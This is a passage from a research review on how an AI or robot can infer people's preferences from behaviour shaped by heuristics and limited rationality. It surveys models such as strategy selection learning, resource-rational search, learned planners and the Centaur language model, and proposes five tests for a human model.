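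All of these drivers were simulated, including the ones in real traffic scenes. The method was also given their rewards and only had to infer their biases. A household robot instead mainly needs to infer what Alice values, and it needs to infer what she overlooks only to help with that. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

### Inferring wants and oversights together

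A small earlier study, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023), did infer both. It describes a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through buildings, and she doesn't know that some of them are unlocked. She goes to the fast food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows which buildings are unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

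In the test version, a simulated person chose between a pink goal and a yellow one in three mazes. The mazes contained blocks with openings that were easy to mistake for solid wall. One simulated person preferred pink but never noticed the openings. She went to pink in the one maze where she could reach it without them and settled for yellow in the other two. An IRL method that inferred only her reward function assigned high probability to her preferring yellow. A method that also modeled whether she had noticed the openings correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

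The maze where pink was freely accessible made this possible. If she had noticed the openings and preferred yellow, she would have gone to yellow in that maze too. If pink had been hidden behind openings in all three mazes, an observer could not have told from her paths whether she preferred yellow or didn't know how to reach pink.

Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people, and 70 percent correctly inferred that Alice preferred pink. In three easier cases, 98 or 99 percent were right about the person's preference. So people do allow for what others may have overlooked, but a fair number still infer the wrong preference. The algorithm had an advantage because Rane and colleagues had specified exactly which oversight it should look for. In a real kitchen, Alice might have overlooked a drawer, an adjustable shelf or something else.

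### People who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) analyzes mathematically what an observer can infer while a person is still learning what works.

The weaker of the two assumptions in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is that the person has "no regret", meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. The paper proves that an observer can then learn which action is best but can't in general learn how much better it is. For example, if Alice always uses the near slot, she loses nothing whether the far slot is worthless or just as good, so her choices don't reveal the difference in value. To find the best action, the observer can assume that whatever she did last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss under this rule is at most 1 more than her own. This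 is mildly encouraging for a robot that sees only the latest arrangement of a room, although the guarantee covers a long series of guesses and provides little assurance about any one of them.

The stronger assumption is that she chooses like a noisy optimizer whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Her mistakes then reveal how strongly she prefers one option. For two slots, the observer can estimate the difference in value from how often she has used each:

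difference = (1 / β) × ln(times near / times far)

Suppose β = 2 and the near slot is really worth 1 more to Alice. While learning, she divides her first 20 jars evenly, then uses the near slot 88 percent of the time. After 100 jars, the observer estimates the difference in value at 0.71, because the early jars make her preference look weaker than it is. After 1,000 jars, the estimate is 0.96.

Both results require that she eventually does about as well as she can. But if the first slot she tries is acceptable and she never tries the other, she may use the worse one for years. The stronger result also requires the observer to know β. Its proponents concede that perfect Boltzmann behavior isn't really bounded rationality, since the person would have to know the exact value of every action before choosing noisily among them.

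### Which rules don't fit?

All these models describe people who calculate what would serve their goals, even if they stop early or leave something out. Each one also has to start from assumptions about how the calculation works, and some heuristics don't fit those assumptions:

| Human model | What the observer needs in advance | A rule it can't express as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation and false beliefs (Evans and colleagues) | The form of the bias and the possible beliefs | Dividing savings evenly without comparing outcomes |
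| Partial plans (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | A short list of goals and the search method | Lowering one's sights when a search goes badly |
| Hidden planning budget (Jacob and colleagues) | The search method | Satisficing, because the search stops when the budget runs out, whatever it has found |
| Depth that varies by state (Kim and colleagues) | The possible depths, and that all share one reward function | A habit that stays the same whatever the reward |
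| Limited attention (Banerjee and colleagues) | The rewards, the objects and the possible biases | Take-the-best, because the person decides what to consider before looking at any of it |
| Learning over time (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*) | That the person ends up close to the best choice | Keeping the first acceptable option and never trying another |

Some of the models can still reproduce the behavior of a heuristic they don't contain, which makes the mismatch hard to detect. Suppose Alice always puts a jar in the first slot she reaches, and a robot assumes this is because she doesn't notice the far slot. If the robot's model subtracts one unit of value for noticing it, as in the vase example, the robot will conclude that the far slot is worth at most one unit more to her than the near one, because otherwise she would have noticed it. This inference is sound if Alice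 weighs the value of paying attention. But if she is following a rule, she would use the near slot even if the far one were worth much more to her.

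## How can heuristics themselves be modeled and learned from data?

To avoid this mistake, the robot needs a model of the person that includes their rule. A programmer could write in a single rule, such as taking the first slot, but people use many rules and rarely say which one they are using. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn each person's rule from a few hundred of that person's choices.

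### Editing, then comparing

Cousins and colleagues model how people decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney. In earlier interviews about such decisions, some people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, while others simply counted the features in each patient's favor. The model therefore has two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or compressing large numbers so that a tenth extra year of life adds less than the first. The person then combines the edited features and picks a patient.

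The model's form follows from four conditions on how often someone picks one option over another:

- The order of presentation makes no difference, so someone who picks A over B 70 percent of the time picks B over A 30 percent of the time.
- How often she picks A over B, and B over C, determines how often she picks A over C.
- For any option and any probability short of certainty, there is a possible rival that it would beat with that probability.
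- The effect of changing two features at once depends only on the effects of changing each one alone.

Cousins and colleagues prove that anyone who meets these conditions chooses by this formula:

P(A over B) = σ( Σ over features of [h(A's value) − h(B's value)] )

Each feature has its own editing function h, which turns the feature's value into points. The S-shaped curve σ turns the difference in points into a probability. In a looser version of the last condition, one or more features can serve as a context that changes how the person edits the others.

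Suppose someone gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents, and σ is the logistic function. If two patients differ only in dependents, she picks one with a single dependent over one with none σ(2) ≈ 88 percent of the time, but she is indifferent between one dependent and two. A model that gives 1 point per dependent would predict that she picks the patient with more dependents σ(1) ≈ 73 percent of the time in both cases.

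With the logistic curve, the formula is the same as the noisy optimizer's for two options, with β = 1 and a patient's total points as the value, but the interpretation is new. A flat stretch in h could mean that the person thinks a second dependent makes no moral difference, or that she ignores it to keep the comparison simple. Her choices would be the same either way, so the model describes how she uses a feature but doesn't separate what she wants from how she simplifies.

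The formula can express some heuristics exactly and others only roughly. Take-the-best fits if the cues are yes-or-no and σ is steep, because each cue can carry more points than all the later ones combined. Tallying also fits when the cues are yes-or-no, but with graded features it can produce circular preferences, which the second condition rules out. Suppose three patients score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three features. Someone who compares two patients at a time by counting the features on which each scores higher will prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. No assignment of points can reproduce these preferences.

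### What the kidney choices revealed

Cousins and colleagues used data from two studies in which people judged up to 60 pairs of patients a day over ten days. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, they had about 383 choices from each of 15 participants in the first study and 330 from each of 40 in the second. They also simulated five decision makers who followed rules from the interviews. They fitted every model separately to each person, using 70 percent of the choices, and tested it on the rest. These are the average shares of choices that each model predicted correctly:

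| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated (5 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

On real people's choices, the two-stage model hardly improves on logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight. The dependents example helps explain why. A model that gives 1 point per dependent gets the probabilities wrong, but it still predicts which patient people are more likely to choose when one has dependents and the other has none. It predicts the wrong patient only when the difference between one dependent and two outweighs the other features. Each feature in the first study had only three possible values, so a straight line had to fit fairly well.

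The argument for the two-stage model therefore depends on how it describes the decision. The fitted curves for a participant labeled P4 suggest that dependents and alcohol consumption mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. Having one dependent instead of none made a much larger difference than having two instead of one. Extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression identified the most important features but did not capture the threshold at one dependent or the interaction between dependents and extra years of life. Its accuracy for P4 was 0.76, against 0.78 for the two-stage model, a gap smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

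Nobody checked this description with P4. The simulated decision makers are a better test because their rules are known. One of them gave a point for having any dependents and another point for waiting more than six years, and the fitted curves rose where the rule added points. The two-stage model predicted four of the five simulated decision makers more accurately than logistic regression or the neural network did. The exception counted the features favoring each patient, which can produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and this is probably why the model did not do better there.

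Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real people violate some of the paper's conditions, and ask whether a model that excludes these violations matches how people decide or how they would like to decide. A model of how people would like to decide might be preferable for an organ allocation system, but a robot trying to explain a kitchen's arrangement needs a model of how people actually decide.

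### How people learn which rule to use

A model that gives each person one fixed rule also fails to capture how people switch between rules. Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed that people learn from experience which strategy works best, a theory they called strategy selection learning (SSL). In one experiment, participants made 168 choices between two investments, with feedback after each one on whether they were right. Take-the-best was the better strategy throughout for some participants, and weighing all the cues was better for the others. The better strategy was right 92 percent of the time and the worse one 58 percent. People's choices agreed with take-the-best increasingly often in the first group and decreasingly often in the second.

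The theory gives each strategy a running score q, which represents how well the person expects it to do:

P(strategy) = its q / total q of all strategies

starting q = payoff for a correct answer × w × b

new q = old q + what the strategy just earned

Only the strategy she used gets the new earnings. b is a strategy's share of her initial preference, and w sets how much experience it takes to change her mind.

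Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, fitted this theory to an earlier experiment in which 24 people chose between shares 180 times. A correct choice earned 7 pence, and each of six cues cost 1 penny. Anyone who bought every cue could make at most 1 penny per choice, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. People who worked out the costs and benefits in advance should therefore have bought few cues from the start. But the average starting preference was 0.41 for take-the-best and 0.59 for weighing all the cues, with w at 18.

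With those figures, take-the-best starts with a score of 7 × 18 × 0.41 = 52 and weighing starts with 74. If someone then uses take-the-best successfully 20 times, netting 5 pence each time, its score rises to 152, and the probability that they use it next is 152 / (152 + 74) = 0.67. After 100 successes, the probability is 0.88. If take-the-best then stops earning anything, they would need about 95 successful uses of weighing, also netting 5 pence each, before they used the two equally often. Rieskamp also uses the theory to explain why participants in a separate experiment by Bröder and Schiffer were slow to adapt when the environment changed.

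An observer also needs the probability of each choice, which is an average over the strategies:

P(choice) = Σ over strategies of P(strategy) × P(choice | strategy, with occasional slips)

The fitted theory assigned an average probability of 0.71 to the choices people made. Even with a figure like this, it can be very uncertain which strategy someone used. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, weighing all the cues predicted 80 percent of choices and take-the-best predicted 71 percent, but their predictions differed on only 39 percent of trials. On those trials, weighing all the cues was right 60 percent of the time.

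### Choosing a rule by its costs and benefits

In SSL, a person learns which strategy works best on average. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that she also learns which features of a problem favor which strategy. She estimates the value of using a strategy on the problem in front of her:

value = expected payoff − c × expected time

The constant c is the value of a unit of her time. To test this, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. Participants then chose a method for each new list, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices.

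Participants chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long reversed lists, 30 percent of the long lists that were nearly sorted, and 27 percent of the short ones. The model predicted that 71 percent of participants would choose it more often where it was better, and 83 percent did. SSL predicted that people would fail to do this, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the training lists and the theory cannot represent the length or order of a list.

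SSL did better than Lieder and Griffiths's model on Rieskamp and Otto's own data, with about half the squared error. This is to be expected because every problem in a given condition favored the same strategy, so looking at features could help little. Lieder and Griffiths add that the comparison limited both theories to two strategies, though people probably have more. In simulations where half the problems suited take-the-best and half suited weighing, SSL fell to chance while their model stayed above 60 percent.

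The cost-benefit theory also gives the probability that a person will use each heuristic, because she is unsure of her estimates of their values. She draws one plausible value for each heuristic from her current beliefs and uses the heuristic with the highest draw. This makes her try heuristics she knows little about.

Suppose Alice is putting away a jar. Using the first slot takes her 1 second, and comparing all the slots takes 10. She expects a better place to save her 15 seconds of reaching over the next month if she uses the jar every day, and 1 second if she hardly uses it. On balance, she expects comparing to save 6 seconds for the everyday jar and lose 8 for the other. If her uncertainty about this difference has a standard deviation of 6 seconds, she uses the first slot with probability 0.16 for the everyday jar and 0.91 for the other. The position of the everyday jar is therefore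 better evidence of where she likes things.

In the laboratory, researchers know the payoffs because they set them. The robot doesn't know what Alice gains from a well-placed jar, because that depends on what she wants, which it is trying to infer. It would have to calculate the probability of each heuristic under each goal she might have. This complicates the calculation, but it also makes her choice of heuristic evidence about her goals. If she compares slots carefully for spices and puts cleaning products wherever they fit, she probably cares more about where the spices go.

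A person's rule can also reflect what she learned first. Bergert and Nosofsky concluded that most of their participants used take-the-best. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (2026) points out, however, that those participants had to learn the cues from feedback, on training problems where take-the-best and weighing the cues always gave the same answer. They may have found one useful cue and had no reason to look for more. People expressing a preference usually already know what matters to them, so they may rely on single cues less often than such experiments suggest.

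### Heuristics at the end of a scale

Both selection theories start with a fixed list of strategies. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by modeling how people discover heuristics. Another way to avoid a fixed list is to treat heuristics as extreme settings of a single adjustable model, as *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) does for tallying and take-the-best.

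Parpart and colleagues begin with linear regression and add a prior for the weight of each cue. For tallying, they assume that the person knows whether each cue counts for or against an option, and expects its weight to be near zero. The width of this prior is η, and a small η means a strong belief that takes a lot of data to overcome.

As η shrinks, all the weights shrink toward zero, but they also become equal to one another. Only their ratios matter for a choice between two options, so the model ends up counting cues. Suppose the data alone suggest a weight of 0.6 for a strong cue and 0.2 for a weak one, each with a standard error of 0.2, and the cues are independent. The estimates with different priors are:

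| Prior width η | Strong cue | Weak cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.256 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.306 | 0.158 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.0182 | 0.0166 | 1.1 |

If the strong cue favors option A and two equally weak cues favor option B, someone with the widest prior chooses A, since 0.595 is more than twice 0.256. Someone with either narrower prior chooses B, which is also the result of tallying.

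Take-the-best needs a different prior. Regression normally adjusts each cue's weight for its overlap with the other cues. Parpart and colleagues use a prior that suppresses this adjustment, so that in the limit each cue's weight depends only on how well that cue predicts by itself. The model produces take-the-best only if it also decides by its single strongest output. If it counts outputs instead, the same prior leads to tallying.

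Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 datasets from the 1999 competition between heuristics and regression. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best on every dataset. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well when their built-in assumptions are roughly right for the environment. This is compatible with Gigerenzer and Brighton's finding that heuristics often beat regression, because ordinary regression is at the other extreme, with no useful prior. But the result counts against the stronger claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. It doesn't show whether people use the heuristics or an intermediate strategy that resembles them.

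For someone fitting a human model, a continuous scale has practical advantages. A program can adjust η a little at a time and see whether the predictions improve, whereas there is nothing halfway between two separate rules. It can also describe a person who mostly counts cues but gives one of them extra weight. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) describes a simple version that works with many heuristics. It first fits the heuristic to the data, then fits a regression with a penalty for moving away from the heuristic's weights:

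total penalty = prediction error + θ × (distance from the heuristic's weights)²

At θ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as θ grows it approaches the heuristic. A researcher could estimate θ from a person's choices to see how closely she follows the rule.

These scales were designed for predicting facts, such as which house costs more, where the weights describe the world. When a choice expresses a preference, the weights may also describe what the person wants. If Alice gives equal weight to ease of reach and keeping similar things together, she may be tallying, or she may care about both equally.

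### Learning the whole human model

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to model people without a list of rules or biases. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The network's structure resembles step-by-step planning, but it learns the details from behavior. To infer what someone wants, the researchers hold the trained network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches the person's.

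Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a person's heuristics and preferences can't both be learned from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The researchers simulated a perfect optimizer and five biased planners in gridworlds, along with a version of each that made random errors. One method trained a network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other method, which had no tasks with known rewards, first trained a network to imitate a perfect optimizer, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. For comparison, they also trained networks to imitate a perfect or noisy optimizer and left them unchanged, and tried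 an exact planning calculation in place of a network.

The scores show how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goal:

| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect optimizer | Network assumes noisy optimizer | Learned, some goals known | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimizer | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
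| Gives in to temptation | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Gives in to temptation, with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the human model worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. Their conclusion holds for the six simulated people who made no random errors. The exact planner always did better than the learned ones with these people, even when they were biased. Its average is lower because it did very badly with several of the people who made random errors. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the comparison doesn't include one.

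The exact planner may have done well with biased people mainly because of how it was tested. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well if the person eventually reaches the best location, because a robot that knows that location can go there and stay. A first-slot rule would be harder to handle, since it changes where the jars end up.

The near-optimal start was essential. When the researchers left it out and trained the network and rewards together from scratch, the average score fell to 3 percent. Yet this version predicted behavior better in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72 percent of the perfect optimizer's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. Its planner and reward function together fitted the behavior, but the reward function was almost useless for helping anyone.

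The assumption that people plan the same way in similar environments is also strong. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use heuristics suited to each. A network trained on how Alice packs a suitcase might then infer the wrong preferences from how she arranged her kitchen. The selection theories suggest a possible remedy. Her way of choosing among heuristics could stay the same even when the heuristics change, so a model could try to learn how she chooses.

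Learning a person's heuristics would still require far more data than a room provides. The simulated people each supplied thousands of complete policies, while a household robot may see only one kitchen. The robot could learn something about how Alice plans by watching her do jobs with an obvious purpose, such as laying the table for six guests. But she may plan very differently when she fills a shelf.

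## Which models of bounded rationality fit people best, and is fit the right test?

A robot that has seen only one of Alice's kitchens can't learn how she plans from scratch, so it has to use a model that fits people in general. Some of the largest comparisons of such models use choices between gambles, where researchers can describe every option exactly and collect thousands of choices.

### Ten thousand gambles

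Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analyzed choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to search whole families of formulas, as well as testing the ones that theorists had proposed. One of the simplest families is a noisy optimizer with a utility function learned from data. It values a gamble by adding up its payoffs' subjective values, each multiplied by its probability. Other families make fewer assumptions:

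| What the model allows | Pairs where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Subjective payoffs (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Subjective payoffs and probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| A mixture of two versions of each, depending on the gambles | 84.2% |
| Anything (an unconstrained neural network) | 84.8% |

None of 21 other well-known theories predicted choices between gambles better than prospect theory. Predictions improved most when a model let the value of one gamble depend on the other. Someone who uses the priority heuristic judges one gamble against the other when she compares their worst outcomes, but so does someone who worries about regretting her choice.

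The mixture model assumes that people use different strategies for different problems, much as in an adaptive toolbox. It learned one utility function that weights gains and losses equally and another that weights losses more. It also learned to take probabilities at face value in some problems and exaggerate small ones in others. It predicts almost as well as the unconstrained network and is much easier to understand, but it complicates preference learning. If a person's dislike of losses depends on which gambles are on offer, a robot still has to decide which utility function describes what she wants.

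Flexible models also need a lot of data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), which introduced the dataset, attributes machine learning's uncertain advantage over psychological theories to scarce data. Peterson and colleagues found that theories devised by people tended to predict better than flexible models when the models had only as much data as earlier experiments provided. But *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a competition in which fairly generic machine learning methods beat psychological theories after training on 210 pairs of gambles. A robot observing one finished kitchen would get far less data than even 210 choices with every option listed.

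### Deriving the heuristics

A choice between two gambles doesn't show how the person made it. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) observed part of that process by hiding the payoffs. Participants chose among six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. They knew the probability of each outcome but had to click to reveal any of the 24 payoffs, and in most conditions they lost points for each click.

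Krueger and colleagues treated the decision about what to uncover next as a planning problem. They used reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal search strategy for each of 50 conditions, which differed in the stakes, the cost of a click, and how unequal the probabilities were. They compared these strategies with how 2,368 people searched.

The calculation reproduced take-the-best, which here means looking only at the most probable outcome, and weighing everything. It also produced two heuristics that the researchers had not seen described before. One combines take-the-best with satisficing, so the person checks the most probable outcome of one gamble after another and stops at the first payoff that is good enough. In the other, she also checks the second most probable outcome of the most promising gambles.

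People used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as predicted. They relied more on the rule of stopping at a good enough payoff when clicks became more expensive, and more on take-the-best when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. This is strong evidence for the resource-rational approach, because the researchers derived the strategies from the task instead of fitting them to people's clicks.

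But people earned only 57 percent as many points as the model. They made 3.8 fewer clicks on average and sometimes picked a gamble without looking at anything. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63 percent of the shortfall to choosing the wrong strategy for the problem. Another 23 percent could reflect factors the model left out, such as the effort of clicking.

That hidden effort would be a problem for an observer who didn't know how much participants cared about points. Suppose one more click would gain someone a net 2 points. She will stop if a point is worth 1 to her and clicking takes 2.5 units of effort. She will also stop if a point is worth 0.2 and clicking takes 0.5, because her choice depends only on the ratio of effort to the value of a point. A model that leaves both quantities free can predict every click and still be wrong by a factor of five about how much she wants the points.

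### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover much more of human behavior with a single model, Centaur. They turned 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, into text and trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses.

For people it had not trained on, Centaur had an average log loss of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the specialized models assigned about 0.57. Centaur also did better when the researchers changed the task. In a game with three options, its log loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a specialized model fitted to a similar game with two. Its uncertainty about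 a choice also helped predict how long people took to respond.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a simpler explanation of people's choices in an experiment where they picked between two products using four expert ratings. Another language model generated the hypothesis that participants counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than tallying, take-the-best or a fixed weighting of the ratings, but not as well as Centaur, which correctly predicted some cases where people followed the most reliable expert even without a tie. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics, which fitted as well as Centaur.

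The researchers concluded that people combine heuristics instead of weighing all the ratings, but these two strategies may differ little. Tallying gives the four ratings weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the researchers' version of take-the-best uses 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two rules' scores equally gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. Someone who weighed all the ratings but trusted some experts more than others could use the same weights.

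### Does Centaur behave like a person?

Centaur's critics argue that predicting someone's next choice is too easy a test. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines for 100 turns, and the better machine becomes the worse one after turn 50. She notices and switches once, on turn 55. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right on 98 of the 99 turns after the first, but it would never switch if it played the game itself.

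Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In a game like the one above, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do, often by sticking with a rule that no longer worked. Namazova and colleagues add that Binz and colleagues' comparison puts the specialized models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately.

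Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play some games by itself. In one that tests how people explore, it scored an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and seemed to explore in a similar way. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Players can get similar average scores by playing differently, but the two papers also disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

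Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions removed, and again with instructions always to answer J. Centaur's predictions got worse, but in both conditions they were still better than the specialized models' predictions on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, instead of understanding the task.

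A robot could try to infer Alice's goal with Centaur by writing each possible goal into the instructions and checking which one makes her behavior most probable. This works only if Centaur's predictions change in the right way when the goal changes. If Centaur still predicts ordinary human choices when the instructions say always to answer J, it may also predict much the same kitchen whatever Alice wants.

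Other critics doubt that Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that very different processes can produce similar outputs. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

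In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection of experiments. It still predicted people's behavior better than the model it came from. This makes it less likely that Centaur had only memorized its training experiments, but it doesn't answer the objections about instructions or about how Centaur behaves when it plays by itself.

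### Language models that expect too much of people

Most household robots that use language models rely on general-purpose assistants with no special training on psychology experiments. The assistants' assumptions about people are hard to inspect, but researchers can test them by asking for predictions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models what people would choose in the gambles that Peterson and colleagues had studied. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had chosen.

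They also tested how models infer what people want from their choices. The models ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular candy. For example, taking that candy over two others is better evidence than taking it when there is no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings and at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes people optimize with some noise. People also tend to treat others as rational, so a robot's inferences can seem sensible to everyone and still be wrong about Alice.

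Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study included newer ones and used data from 208,021 people. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training generally made the models worse at predicting people, and the gap grew in newer generations. For Alibaba's instruction-following Qwen models, the average effect size rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but the base models were improving over the same period.

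The gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may learn human heuristics from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly improved its predictions. A robot given such facts about Alice might therefore be no better at predicting how she fills a shelf.

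The trend toward more rational answers does not hold for every kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. However, these experiments measure a model's own answers, while a robot needs the model's predictions of Alice's choices.

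### Same choices, different wants

Suppose Alice turns down a coin flip that would win her $110 or lose her $100. In one model, she feels losses twice as strongly as gains, so the bet is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45 to her. In another, she picks the option whose worst outcome is better. Both models predict that she will refuse this bet and similar ones. But under the first she is avoiding something she dislikes, while under the second she may be missing a bet she would have wanted had she considered all of it.

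A new kind of choice could distinguish these two models. Suppose a robot adviser offers her 100 such flips as a package and tells her only the total at the end. The expected gain is $500, and the chance of losing money overall is about 31 percent. Even if losses count double, the package is worth roughly +285 to her, so the first model predicts she will accept. The worst possible outcome is a loss of $10,000, so the second model predicts she will refuse.

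Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many different goals can fit all of a person's behavior, so some models will always make the same predictions. A model can also predict people's behavior better but infer their goals less accurately, as Shah and colleagues found when they trained a planner and rewards together from scratch.

A plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that a model has captured how people choose, either. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a language model that learned to reason about gambles to predict people's choices. Its reasoning used heuristics and also delay discounting, although the gambles were described only by their payoffs and probabilities, with no mention of delays.

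The same problem affects the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In their 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what such feedback measures, since people who satisfice may stop before they have properly compared the answers. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would also reproduce their shortcuts.

### Five tests for a human model

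A model for preference learning should therefore do more than predict familiar choices. Five tests seem reasonable:

1. It should predict behavior in new settings, because a robot that acts on its conclusions will change the options people have.
2. It should recover the right reward from people whose goals the researchers already know. For example, they could ask some people to arrange a kitchen for a child and others to arrange it for a busy cook, then see whether the model can tell which is which.
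3. It should agree with evidence about the process, such as what people look at first and how long they take. This can separate models that predict the same choices.
4. It should have few free parameters. A very flexible human model can explain away any evidence about what the person wants.
5. An observer should be able to compute with it, since inference means simulating the person under many possible goals.

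The table scores five kinds of model on these tests. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies discussed so far tested.

| Human model | New settings | Known goals | Process data | Free parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy optimizer | Fair: good on new gambles, weaker in road-crossing and driving tasks | Mixed: can misjudge the aims of unskilled players | Poor: no account of search | Few | Easy in small settings |
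| Planning-limited | Fair: better than unlimited planning in the same tasks | Promising: usually right in one test with five people | Fair: stronger chess players appear to search more | Few in simple versions | Moderate |
| Resource-rational | Good: predicts changes of strategy across 50 conditions | Simulated people only | Good: matches clicks and memory for obstacles | Few | Hard |
| Heuristic toolbox | Mixed: depends on predicting which rule people will use | — | Mixed: search order often fits, stopping often doesn't | Few per rule, but the list can grow | Easy once the list is fixed |
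| Learned from data | Good at predicting the next choice, worse at acting alone | Simulated people only, and poor without extra assumptions | Mixed: predicts response times, but has superhuman recall | Very many | Easy to run, hard to use for inferring goals |

Resource-rational models best fit the evidence about how people decide, but they are the hardest to use. In Krueger and colleagues' task, there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sets of uncovered payoffs, even before counting the different values those payoffs could have. An observer that didn't know the goal would have to solve such a problem for each goal it considered. A practical compromise might be to derive a few good heuristics in advance and use only those for inference.

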